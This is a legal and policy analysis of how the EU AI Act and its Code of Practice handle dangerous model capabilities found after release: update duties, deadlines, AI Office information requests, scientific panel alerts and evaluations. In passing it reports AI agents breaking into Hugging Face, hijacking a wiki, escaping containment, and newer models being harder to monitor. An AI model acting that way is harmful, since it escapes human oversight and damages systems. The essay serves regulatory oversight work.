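Measure 7.2 of the European Commission's chapter matters most for late discoveries. It requires the signatory to justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used. The signatory must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to go ahead.

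Suppose the provider in the September example argued in March that the risk of cyberattacks was acceptable because its model could not carry out complex attacks in a test range. It might have named a condition that would defeat this argument, such as a credible demonstration that the model can complete such an attack with publicly available tools. It would then have very little room for argument in September. But providers write these conditions themselves, and "a significant increase in cyber capabilities" would arguably satisfy the measure too, while leaving almost everything open to dispute. A condition is much more useful if somebody outside the company could check whether it has been met.

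Measure 7.3 requires the report to include all evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, an account of how the provider elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. That comparison commits the provider to a claim about the most its model can do, and a capability finding usually contradicts that claim. A careful reader at the AI Office might even have anticipated the problem if the March report gave a token budget that AISI's work had shown to be too small.

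Martino Lena objects that regulators cannot see some of the choices behind safety claims, such as what a company accepts as a conclusive evaluation and when it stops testing. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. For signatories, Measures 7.2 and 7.3 already require much of this disclosure, since a provider can hardly explain its margins and its elicitation without revealing where it stopped. But the provider does not have to present stopping as a decision or explain why it did not test further.

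The rest of the report describes the model, its versions and its uses, and attaches reports from the outside evaluators who took part in the assessment. Under Measure 7.5 it also covers material changes to the wider risk landscape, such as a newly discovered scaling law. The glossary's definition of a scaling law includes the effect of inference compute on performance, so a provider that found its model's hacking ability still improving at very large token budgets might well have something to report under this measure.

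### When an update is due

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined".

Reasonable grounds are less than proof. Measure 1.2 requires the full assessment whenever these grounds exist, so a provider should not spend a month on a full evaluation to decide whether it has them. The provider can still take a few days to check whether the researchers' claim is credible, because an email from strangers with no logs attached may not be reasonable grounds.

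An update is required only if the report's justification has been undermined, and a surprising test result does not always do that. Suppose the provider had assumed in March that its tests might understate the model's hacking ability sevenfold, and had put the higher tier's safeguards in place. The researchers' success would then fall within that margin, the argument in the report would still hold, and the AI Office would already know about the possibility. If the provider had argued only that the model lacked this ability, the researchers' success would refute the argument.

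The provider's decision in the first week therefore matters a great deal. Once it has reasonable grounds, it must produce an updated report and a changelog explaining how and why the report changed, even if the new assessment confirms that the risks are acceptable. If it decides it has no such grounds, it doesn't have to update the report, and the AI Office may hear nothing for months. The main check on this decision is the record of key decisions that Measure 10.1 requires, which the AI Office can ask to see.

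Measure 7.6 gives five examples of grounds for an update.

| Example in Measure 7.6 | Kind of capability finding that fits |
|---|---|
| A condition that the provider listed in the report has come true | Any finding the provider foresaw and wrote down |
| The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do) have changed or will change materially | A model does more after further training, or with new tools or more inference compute |
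| The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed or will change materially | Customers start running a chat model as an agent, which makes new dangers visible |
| A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one | An attack that nearly succeeded, whether with this model or a competitor's |
| Developments undermine the validity of past tests, improve the state of the art in testing, or otherwise suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate | A hidden ability, a way around the safeguards, or a strong result from a similar model |

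Because these are only examples, a finding that matches none of them can still require an update.

None of the five examples mentions broken safeguards by name, although Measure 1.3 does in its list of reasons to review the Framework. A published method for defeating a model's refusals fits best under the last example, because if the provider relied on those refusals to justify the risk, its assessment is now materially inaccurate. A dangerous ability that researchers bring out in a competitor's model also fits best there. The fourth example covers similar models only when there has been an incident or a near miss, so a successful laboratory test on a competitor's model counts only if it is strong enough to cast doubt on the provider's own assessment.

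### Near misses and similar models

The example about near misses seems best read as an illustration of the general test, so that a near miss matters when it undermines the justification. Read literally, the example covers any near miss, however minor, whereas the parallel example in Measure 1.3 covers only incidents and near misses "likely to indicate" unacceptable risks. This difference could suggest that the drafters wanted every near miss to trigger an update, but then a minor scare at one company would oblige every signatory with a comparable model to run a full assessment, which is hard to accept.

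It is debatable whether the September finding is a near miss, because the attack took place in a practice network. The provider must update the Model Report either way, because the researchers' result suggests that the March assessment was materially inaccurate.

The example could matter more in a case like the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, report that OpenAI attributed the break-in to agents built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. The lawyers' dispute over whether the Act covers an unreleased research model does not concern GPT-5.6 Sol. If that model was on the EU market and had a Model Report, its involvement in the incident meant OpenAI had to ask whether its reasons for accepting the risks still held. Other signatories with models of similar ability and design had reason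 to ask the same about theirs.

### An ability that was there all along

The provider in the September example could point out that its model is the same one it released in March, and that only people's knowledge of its capabilities has changed.

This does not remove the duty to update, because the example about inaccurate assessments applies even if the model has not changed. It requires only that developments "suggest" the assessment is materially inaccurate. On that wording, AISI's work on token budgets might be enough to trigger the duty for a signatory that had tested its model with a small budget, even if no outsider had ever worked on the model.

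Under the Code, a model's capabilities can also change while its parameters stay the same, for example through additional tools or more inference compute. So if somebody releases agent software that lets ordinary customers do far more with the model, there is a good argument that its capabilities, or at least its affordances, have changed. Measure 7.6 does not require the provider to have caused the change.

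The provider could answer that the glossary defines elicitation as measuring the full range of abilities that "can likely be attained". That range includes abilities nobody has yet elicited, so a better technique reveals more of it without enlarging it. If the researchers used only a better prompt, the provider seems to be right. If they used a new agent setup, the case is closer, and the argument for a change is probably stronger.

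Measure 7.6 lists "changed" capabilities and an "inaccurate" assessment as separate examples, but the rule on regular updates mentions only change.

### The six-monthly update

If a model is among a signatory's most capable models on the market, the signatory must send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months, whether or not anybody has found anything. Measure 1.2 requires a full assessment for these updates too, so the provider cannot simply put a new date on the old report. It need not send one in three situations:

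- the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report or update;
- the signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model for every systemic risk the signatory has identified.

In the September example, the first regular update would have been due on 2 September, five days before the researchers contacted the provider. An update sent then would have been out of date within a week, and the next would not be due until March 2027. If the provider had instead relied on the exception for unchanged models, the AI Office would still have only the original report.

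That exception could do real damage if "have not changed" covers a model whose abilities the provider had misjudged. Suppose the provider decides in September that the finding falls within its safety margin, so it owes no immediate update. In March 2027 it adds that the model is unchanged, so it owes no regular update either. A year after release, the AI Office would have a report with test results that the provider knows are far too low.

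The wording and context favour the provider. "Changed" is an odd word for an ability that was always there, and the drafters explicitly describe a mistaken assessment elsewhere in the same measure. METR's sample Framework repeats the exception almost word for word. It also requires a full assessment when the assumptions behind an acceptance decision change materially, which would cover a misjudged ability, but that requirement is in a separate paragraph and a company could leave it out.

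The purpose of the exception counts against the provider. The exception spares companies from sending the same report twice, and there is no reason to spare a company from correcting a report it knows is wrong. The Code's ninth recital, which calls purposive interpretation "particularly important", supports giving weight to this purpose. On balance, the exception is better read as applying only while the last report still describes the model's abilities correctly.

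The exception is also narrow. Under the general rule, a change in capabilities requires an update only if it is material. The exception has no such qualifier, so read literally, even a small change rules it out. A provider that has trained its model further since the last report, or connected it to a new tool, would struggle to rely on it. The exception therefore mainly covers models that the provider has frozen, which business customers often prefer because their own software then behaves predictably.

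The six-monthly updates do not cover older models once the provider has better ones on sale, so they would not cover the 2025 model with weak filters that researchers used against water utilities. Its provider would have to send the AI Office an update only under the general rule, and only after accepting that its justification had been undermined.

### How long the provider may take

If a provider deliberately makes a change that requires an update, such as giving the model new tools, it must finish the assessment and the update before it offers the changed model to customers. Measure 7.6 sets no fixed deadline for discoveries. Once a signatory knows of the grounds for an update, it "should" finish the work in "a reasonable amount of time". That "should" is weaker than the "will" used in most of the Code's promises.

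Under Measure 7.7, a signatory must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of a "confirmed" update, meaning one that has the approvals required by the company's own governance procedures. The company therefore largely controls when the five days start.

For the September example, a fairly diligent provider's timetable might look like this.

| 2026 | Step | Limit in the Code |
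|---|---|---|
| 7 September | The researchers tell the provider | None |
| 7 to 11 September | The provider checks that the claim is credible and plans the tests | None |
| 14 September to 9 October | Full evaluation with the new agent setup | 20 business days, given as adequate for most evaluations |
| 12 to 16 October | The provider decides whether the risk is acceptable, rewrites the report and approves it on the 16th | None |
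| By 23 October | The AI Office gets access to the updated report | Five business days after approval |

The AI Office would learn of the finding up to 46 days after the provider did. If the model had broken into a real company's network and the provider had become aware of it on 7 September, an initial incident report would have been due by 12 September, before the provider starts its main tests in the timetable above. The researchers may be free to publish from 19 October, so the AI Office could read about the ability in their paper before it sees the provider's account.

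Finding outside evaluators could also delay the report. A full assessment requires them, and a provider with none on contract might search for them first. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search. If the call ran from 14 September to 9 October, the outside evaluation took another 20 business days, and approval came a week later on 13 November, the report could reach the AI Office as late as 20 November.

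A worse finding can also take longer to report. The updated report sets out the results of the full assessment, and a provider that concludes the risk is unacceptable has to add safeguards and assess the model again. It may go through two or three assessments before it has an acceptable result to report. The provider can tell the AI Office earlier, but Measure 7.6 does not clearly require it to.

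The provider can add safeguards before the report is ready. It must update the report before making a deliberate change only if that change makes the update necessary. A stricter filter on hacking requests would normally strengthen the case for the model, so the provider could install it in September and describe it in October.

The Code allows 20 business days for most evaluations and six months for the regular update, so a provider that took six months to report a finding about one of its leading models would be treating an urgent update as a routine one. Under the third recital, scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, which suggests less time for a finding that a model can attack hospitals than for a modest rise in a benchmark score. On these grounds, reporting on 23 October looks defensible, but a report in late January would be hard to defend unless the tests had run into real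 difficulties.

### Delaying the full report

Measure 7.7 also lets a signatory delay giving the AI Office a Model Report, or an update to one, by up to 15 business days. In the September example, that would move the deadline from 23 October to 13 November. The extension applies only if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory sends an interim report without delay.

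The delay probably isn't available here. Its stated purpose is "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model", and the September model has been on sale since March. The provider could answer that the measure expressly covers updates, which nearly always concern models already on the market. But an update can also coincide with a launch, because the Code allows one Model Report for several models when the provider cannot explain its work on one without the other. The provider might then have to update a joint report just as it releases the second model.

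If the AI Office did allow the delay, it would still receive an interim report, which must give the justification, the conditions that would invalidate it and how the provider reached its decision (Measures 7.2 and 7.5). The test results and sample outputs would come later, so the Office's staff could see what the provider had concluded by 23 October but would have to wait to check whether the evidence supported it.

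### Updating the Framework

The September finding concerns more than one model. If the provider tested its model with too few tokens in March, it probably tested its other models the same way, and it needs to correct the method.

Measure 1.3 requires a signatory to assess its Framework every 12 months from the time it places a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the Framework's adequacy or its own adherence to it. One example given is a model that "has developed" materially changed capabilities. Like the wording of Measure 7.6, this fits a hidden ability poorly. The general condition fits well, because a Framework whose tests missed a model's ability to attack a network is arguably inadequate, whether or not the model "developed" that ability after release.

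In the assessment, the signatory asks whether its processes suit the risks of its models, now and over the next 12 months, and lists any instances in which it did not follow the Framework, with the reasons. In the September example, the provider may have sold a model for six months without the safeguards the Framework sets for its true tier. It is debatable whether this counts as failing to follow the Framework, since the provider acted on the test results it had, but the provider would be wise to record it anyway. The provider may also have to correct its forecasts. Measure 1.1 requires the Framework to estimate when the provider will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached, and the September model may already be above that tier.

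The signatory must update the Framework without undue delay after the assessment. Under Measure 1.4, it must give the AI Office unredacted access to the updated Framework within five business days of confirming the update. Each update must include a changelog describing how and why the Framework changed.

This could be the faster route. Suppose the provider decides in September to raise the token budget for all its hacking tests and approves the new Framework on 25 September. The AI Office would get access by 2 October, three weeks before the Model Report, and the changelog would have to give the reason for the change. But the Office would learn very little from a vague changelog ("to reflect advances in elicitation"), and Measure 1.4 does not oblige the signatory to hand over the underlying assessment.

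### What the public can see

Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, and of updates to them, "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The measure sets no deadline, and it exempts Model Reports for models that count as similarly safe or safer.

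The Code does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so in practice the signatory makes the first judgement. After the September finding, there would be a good case for publishing. Other companies have to take account of information about similar models, which they can do only if they hear about it. Publishing would also help hospitals and their security suppliers prepare. The provider might object that its summary would draw attackers to the model before the new filters had been shown to work. That is a fair reason to leave out the agent setup and perhaps to wait a few weeks, but a poor reason never to publish.

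Model Reports go to the AI Office under the Act's confidentiality rules, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has updated one. They mostly have to rely on companies' promises and on the few cases that become public.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026, is one such promise. OpenAI describes it as a public document on specific regulatory obligations, and it covers model reporting. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company commits to reassess at least every six months whether to update its Model Reports. Measure 7.6 is stricter because it requires signatories to send an updated report on a leading model every six months unless an exception applies. OpenAI's commitment meets that requirement only if the company decides to update whenever no exception applies. Blockport also mentions material changes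 in capability and riskier integrations as reasons for an update, but neither clearly covers an existing ability that OpenAI had misjudged.

The document's idea of systemic risk may also affect what OpenAI regards as material. It includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Code contains no such figures. If OpenAI used them as the threshold for when a finding undermines its justification, it might see no need for an update after finding that a model could shut down a single hospital.

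Incident reports are a little more visible. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission confirmed in September 2026 that OpenAI had filed one after its agents took over a German wiki. Nothing was stolen, nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, and it is unclear which obligation the report was meant to fulfil. Bastians and Herbosch note that OpenAI also told European regulators about the Hugging Face break-in, though they warn that future incidents may not be reportable. Both cases suggest that a large provider will sometimes tell the AI Office more than the law clearly requires. But the break-in, at least, was public knowledge, and how a company handles a public incident is weak evidence of whether it would report an awkward test result that only its own staff had seen.

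### Should there be a deadline?

TNW criticises the rules for setting no obvious reporting deadline when a model behaves in unintended ways but causes no concrete harm. Arnold and Llerena use the Hugging Face case to argue for better information-sharing requirements. GovAI objects more generally that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks and what they tell the AI Office about them. Its priorities include processes for monitoring and escalating new findings after release, and a named response for each capability threshold. Having to name responses beforehand would make it harder for a provider to delay deciding what to do.

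There are reasonable arguments for the flexible rule. A deadline needs a starting date, and evidence of a dangerous ability often builds up gradually, from a forum post to a preprint to a successful replication. A company rushing to meet a deadline would send a worse report, possibly with the same testing mistakes as the first. The provider's duty to restrict a model whose risks are unacceptable applies whether or not the report is finished. And the AI Office has limited capacity to read early warnings. The Code's chairs and vice-chairs wrote in 2025 that its staff were excellent but few, and constantly faced urgent deadlines.

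These arguments justify giving the provider time to finish the assessment, but they are much weaker reasons for telling the AI Office nothing in the meantime. For serious incidents, the Code already requires signatories to send a short first report, even if the cause is still uncertain, and a full account later. Measure 7.7 similarly provides for a short interim Model Report before the full one. A first notice for capability findings could state what the researchers achieved, which versions of the model are affected, and what the provider has done so far. The number of notices would probably be manageable for the AI Office, since the chairs expected only about 5 to 15 providers to have systemic-risk duties.

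The AI Office could shorten the process somewhat without changing the Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it can issue guidance to clarify the Code's concepts. Under the Code's ninth recital, signatories are to interpret the chapter in line with such guidance. The Office could therefore publish what it considers a "reasonable amount of time" and state that the exception for unchanged models does not cover a misjudged ability. Requiring a first notice before the assessment is complete would probably need new text in the Code, because Measure 7.6 bases the updated report on the assessment's results.

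The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, with the first review due no later than summer 2027, and will then invite signatories to sign any revised version. A signatory that dislikes a new deadline can decline to sign, and the Commission confirms that a company may withdraw from the Code at any time. The Code's chairs had recommended emergency updates, for very rare cases, that could take effect immediately.

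## How the AI Office obtains information

If the provider in the September example decides that the researchers' result falls within its safety margin, it can comply with the Code without telling the AI Office about the result. A provider that has not signed the Code has no Model Report to update. In both cases, the AI Office depends on its own questions and on what scientists, customers and national authorities tell it.

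### Formal requests

Article 91 allows the Commission to demand the documentation that the provider of any general-purpose model drew up under Articles 53 and 55, such as its technical file and its records of adversarial testing. The Commission can also demand "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" with the Act. The additional information matters more when a capability is discovered after release, because a provider that never wrote up the researchers' result has no document to hand over but can still answer questions about it.

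A request for information must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and include the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act lets the Commission choose the deadline. Lawyers may answer for a company, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if a provider intentionally or negligently ignores a request or answers it badly. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a maximum of 1%, but that is Article 99's limit for misleading answers to national authorities.

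Suppose the Commission asks in October for the provider's evidence on the model's hacking ability, and the provider sends its results from March. The results are genuine, but the answer is incomplete and probably misleading, because the provider has known since 7 September that the model can do much more. If it had sent the same results on 1 September, that would have been the best answer it had. A fine would then depend on whether the provider was negligent in not knowing that the model could do more, for example because it had ignored AISI's work on token budgets.

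Article 91 does not require a provider to correct an answer that later evidence has made out of date. A provider that answered on 1 September could therefore stay silent about new evidence it found by 7 September, and the Commission would have to ask again. The Commission could try to request updates in advance, such as a monthly list of new findings for a year. A provider might object that information that does not yet exist cannot be necessary for assessing its compliance today, and the Act does not settle the point.

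### Can the AI Office ask about new capabilities in general?

The Commission can ask for existing documentation without showing why it needs each item. It can ask for other information only if that information is necessary for assessing compliance. A provider could argue that a question about newly found abilities fails this test, because discovering an ability is not a breach.

That argument is weak for a systemic-risk model. Article 55(1)(b) requires the provider to keep assessing possible systemic risks, and the Commission cannot tell whether a provider has reassessed a risk without knowing what new evidence the provider had. The Commission also does not have to suspect a breach before it requests information, because Article 91 refers to assessing compliance, which on its ordinary meaning includes a routine check.

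The AI Office's requests for information still need limits, and the closest guidance comes from competition law, where the Commission has similar powers. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's demand for information from the cement company HeidelbergCement because it described the suspected infringement too vaguely for anyone to judge whether the questions were necessary. In competition cases the Commission also cannot force a company to admit an infringement, although the company must answer factual questions. If the courts treat Article 91 in the same way, the AI Office should name the duty it is checking and the models it is asking about, and ask what the provider found and did, not whether it broke the law.

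| Question to a provider | Does Article 91(1) allow it? |
|---|---|
| What are your current evaluation results for this model? | Yes, because they are part of the documentation that the provider must keep |
| Since release, what evidence have you received that this systemic-risk model is better at hacking than you had assessed, and what did you do about it? | Yes, because the answer shows whether the provider kept assessing the risk |
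| Which hacking tasks can your model complete? (to the provider of a model below the compute threshold) | Probably, because the answer bears on whether the model belongs in the systemic-risk class |
| What unexpected abilities have you found in any model you have trained? | Probably not, because it covers harmless abilities and research models that may be outside the Act |

The AI Office can ask a fairly general question about dangerous capabilities, as long as it limits the question to systemic risks and to models covered by the Act. It could even send the same question to every provider of a systemic-risk model twice a year. That would largely make up for the lack of a reporting duty, although a provider could still withhold a finding until the next request.

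### Informal dialogues

The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool for assessing compliance and clarifying questions. The Office held such dialogues before August 2026 and expects them to continue, and perhaps intensify, now that it has formal powers. It may use those powers if a dialogue does not resolve its concerns.

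Article 91(2) of the Act lets the AI Office start a "structured dialogue" with a provider before sending a request for information. This is similar to a "technical compliance dialogue", a phrase the Act does not use. In either dialogue, the Office can ask a broad question without having to show that the information is necessary, and the provider can mention an unconfirmed result that it might hesitate to put in a Model Report. In the September example, a phone call in the first week could give the AI Office six weeks' more notice than the updated report.

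However, a provider can decline to answer an informal question. Pisonero Hernández, writing for the news agency Agence Europe before the powers took effect, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying that requests for information "will become mandatory" in August 2026. The fines for misleading information probably still don't cover informal answers, because Article 101 mentions those fines together with requests under Article 91.

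Some informal access goes through other EU bodies. Anthropic has offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and ENISA also supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office, according to Pisonero Hernández. If ENISA noticed a hacking ability in a model, the AI Office could learn of it that way. But providers choose whether to offer access, and they are less likely to do so if they have something to hide.

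Christoph warns that if early dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the AI Office is reluctant to confront them. Formal requests matter most for providers that have not signed the Code. According to the Commission's guidelines, which Christoph cites, these providers can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detail.

### The scientific panel's alerts

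The Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class.

The September finding would probably satisfy the first ground. The researchers identified a particular model and showed a particular attack, and the model is on sale across the EU. The panel only needs reason to suspect a concrete risk, though a provider could argue that success in a practice network does not amount to one.

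For this ground, Article 90 requires a "risk at Union level" but doesn't require the risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, which avoids an argument that could defeat the duty to reassess. The panel could therefore send an alert about the 2025 model that researchers used against water utilities, even if newer models had overtaken it and, on the narrow reading, its provider had no duty under Article 55. The second ground is useful for small but very capable models whose providers may not have to notify the Commission.

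An alert must give a contact point for the provider, describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Members can start preparing an alert at any time on their own initiative.
2. A simple majority of the members must approve it, which means at least 31 if the panel has all 60. The panel's rules may allow a silence procedure, in which a member who does not object counts as agreeing.
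3. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or request measures. If it asks the panel for more evidence, the alert does not count as complete until the evidence arrives.
4. The Office informs the European Artificial Intelligence Board before it acts. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert.

This procedure could be quicker than waiting for the provider. If the researchers told panel members on 7 September and the panel sent a complete alert two weeks later, the AI Office would have to decide by 5 October. Even a diligent provider's updated Model Report would not arrive until 23 October.

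The panel must find out about the capability before it can send an alert. The Commission chose its members for relevant skills, such as evaluating models' capabilities and assessing cyber offence. Three members can ask the chair to arrange a hearing with outsiders to gather evidence for an alert. But the Commission must publish the hearing's conclusions, so a hearing is a poor place to discuss an agent setup that attackers could copy.

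The panel's independence also limits what its members know. They cannot work for a provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, which excludes the people most likely to have seen an unpublished finding. The regulation does not seem to provide any pay for alerts that members write on their own initiative, because the Commission pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested.

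The panel can also ask the Commission to question a provider. The request must come from a member whom the Commission has appointed as rapporteur for one of the panel's tasks, and at least a third of the members must authorise it. The rapporteur must show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether to agree. If it does, only the rapporteur and up to two colleagues see the answers, for a limited time.

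Unlike an ordinary request, a request from the scientific panel under Article 91(3) does not have to be linked to a provider's compliance. The information must instead be necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks, which include warning of possible systemic risks and helping to develop methods for evaluating models. The panel could therefore ask several providers how their models' hacking abilities had changed since release. But it can do so only if the Commission appoints a rapporteur and the AI Office approves the request.

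The European Commission's accounts of the panel's work up to late November 2026 do not mention a qualified alert. An alert could have gone unannounced, since the regulation requires the Commission to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations but does not list alerts. The panel has already influenced enforcement by an easier route than an alert. On 9 October it held a special meeting on incidents in which companies lost control of their models, how easily people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. It has since contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Unlike a qualified alert, this did not require a majority vote under Article 90, but it also did not oblige the AI Office to respond within two weeks.

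### Customers and national authorities

Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, which the Act calls downstream providers, can complain to the AI Office under Article 89. They may notice a new capability early because they connect models to the tools and agent software that bring out such capabilities.

A complaint must allege an infringement of the Act, though, and a dangerous ability is not an infringement. The customer has to name the provision concerned, describe the facts and explain why the provider has broken the rule. If a company builds a security product on the September model and finds that the model can attack networks on its own, it would struggle to show a breach of Article 55 because it doesn't know what the provider has done to reassess the risk. It has a better case under Article 53(1)(b), because it can compare the ability with the information the provider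 gave it about the model's capabilities and limitations. If that information still dates from March, the company can argue that the provider has failed to keep it up to date.

The Act sets no deadline for the AI Office to deal with a complaint. Customers also have commercial reasons to stay quiet, since a company whose product depends on one model may not want to annoy the supplier or tell its own customers that the product contains a model capable of effective attacks. A hospital that only uses the product is not a downstream provider, and neither are the researchers.

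Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a national market surveillance authority, which polices AI products in its country. Article 88(2) allows that authority to ask the Commission to use its powers over the model if this is necessary and proportionate to help with the authority's own tasks, but the Commission does not have to agree. An authority examining the security product, for example, might ask the Commission to question the model's provider. Without such an investigation, it would find it harder to justify a request about the model alone.

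A national authority can also ask the scientific panel for help with an investigation. The request goes to the AI Office, which assesses it within two weeks, so the Office may learn of a dangerous capability this way.

Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a complaint tool, a reporting channel for downstream providers and a whistleblower tool. The whistleblower tool could matter a good deal when only a provider's own staff know about a dangerous capability.

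The AI Office can act on public findings without waiting for anyone to send them. Under Article 89(1) it can take the actions it needs to monitor providers, and the Commission can send an Article 91 request without a complaint or an alert. The Office also follows the research. According to Uuk, in November 2026 it gave the Act's Advisory Forum an overview of technological developments, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. In the September example, the Office could question the provider as soon as it read the researchers' paper in October.

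### The requests of August 2026

The Commission first requested information under Article 91 three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August and says they were titled "Simple request for information". Virkkunen confirmed them to the press two days later, in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* ("EU asks AI developers to detail their security practices").

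The title resembles "simple request", a term from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under that law, a company can ignore a simple request without risking a fine, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. The Commission has to issue a formal decision to compel a reply. Euractiv describes a similar sequence for the AI Act, in which the Commission sends a second request if the first goes unanswered and the company faces a fine only after that. The AI Act makes no such distinction. Article 91 requires providers to supply the information, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request, so the Commission could fine a company that ignored the August letter without sending a second request.

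Reports differ on how many companies received which questions. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, states that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about safety and security and asked about copyright later. Euractiv reports that it asked more than 30 companies about copyright, and only certain developers of the most advanced models about security. Euractiv's version is more convincing because it comes from an interview with Virkkunen in the week of the requests. It also fits her statement to the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and Mätzler's account of general questions for all recipients and additional ones on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models.

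Not every leading developer received the security questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some developers. She did not name the recipients but later confirmed to Reuters that they included Chinese companies.

From Virkkunen's descriptions, the security questions covered three topics:

- **Security.** The Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model. It also asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.
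- **Outside evaluation.** It asked how much access companies give external evaluators and what they do with safety recommendations from outside.
- **Monitoring.** It asked how companies monitor the use of their models after release.

The August letters seem to have been a routine check that the summer's break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere made more urgent. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) ("AI: after a series of incidents, the EU demands information") presents them as a response to the break-ins, and the question about secure environments clearly reflects those events. But the copyright questions are unrelated, and routine requests were a likely first step soon after 2 August anyway. Christoph had suggested in May that the AI Office begin by sending such requests to all signatories, to establish a baseline before any specific failure.

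By 9 October Virkkunen was assessing the responses, so at least some companies had answered within 46 days. The Commission has not published any answers. Virkkunen also told Reuters that regulators were giving companies guidance on how to evaluate their models and how much time the assessments require. This guidance might eventually help define the "reasonable amount of time" that the Code allows for updating a Model Report.

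### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

By mid-October, the AI Office had sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary documents insufficient. Further questions seem to have followed in November. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions only the October requests, but Uuk's newsletter of 24 November describes the Commission as asking for additional information. The panel's contribution also suggests a second round, since Euronews reported the first requests only five days after the panel's special meeting.

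According to the Commission, the companies had to describe every instance in which a model breached containment, state whether the EU was affected, and explain how their practices had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. Both companies had replied by early December, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission was assessing the replies.

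The question about "all instances" covers far more than the incidents that the companies had to report. A model might escape from its test environment, affect nothing important and stop when an engineer notices. Because nobody was harmed, a signatory would not have to report this as a serious incident, but it would still have to include it in its answer. The question about monitoring does not depend on an incident, because it concerns a property of new models that could make future dangers harder to notice.

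These questions are the best evidence so far that the Commission will use Article 91 for dangers that have not yet caused harm, but weaker evidence that it can discover them. The break-ins were already public when the AI Office asked about containment, and it asked about monitoring because of existing reports. The August questions, as Virkkunen describes them, were mostly about procedures. A provider could accurately describe its programme for outside evaluators without mentioning that one of them had got its model to attack a test range.

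The AI Office could close much of that gap by adding a question that asks each provider to list the significant capability findings it has received since release. It would then have to read and check the answers. Pisonero Hernández reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. According to Christoph, the policy group Pour Demain considers the Office's projected staffing inadequate and recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. In a letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups point out that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including the results of companies' evaluations.

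## How the AI Office evaluates a model

Article 92 lets the AI Office check a provider's account of its model by testing the model itself. A provider that refuses access risks the same maximum fine as one that ignores a request for information.

### The two grounds

Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model on either of two grounds. First, it may evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether the provider meets its obligations, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. Second, for systemic-risk models only, it may run an evaluation to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular following a qualified alert" from the scientific panel.

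The Act does not define "insufficient". A refusal or a vague reply would clearly count, and a complete and honest reply probably can too. If the Commission asks the provider in the September example about hacking, the provider might send everything it has, which is a set of tests with a small token budget. The Office still could not tell whether the provider had properly assessed the risk. Since the evaluation is meant to check compliance, that information should count as insufficient.

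The compliance ground is slow because the Office must first request information under Article 91. If it relied only on documents that a company had volunteered, the company could object that the Office had skipped this request. The Office has already sent such requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could evaluate their models on this ground if it finds their replies insufficient.

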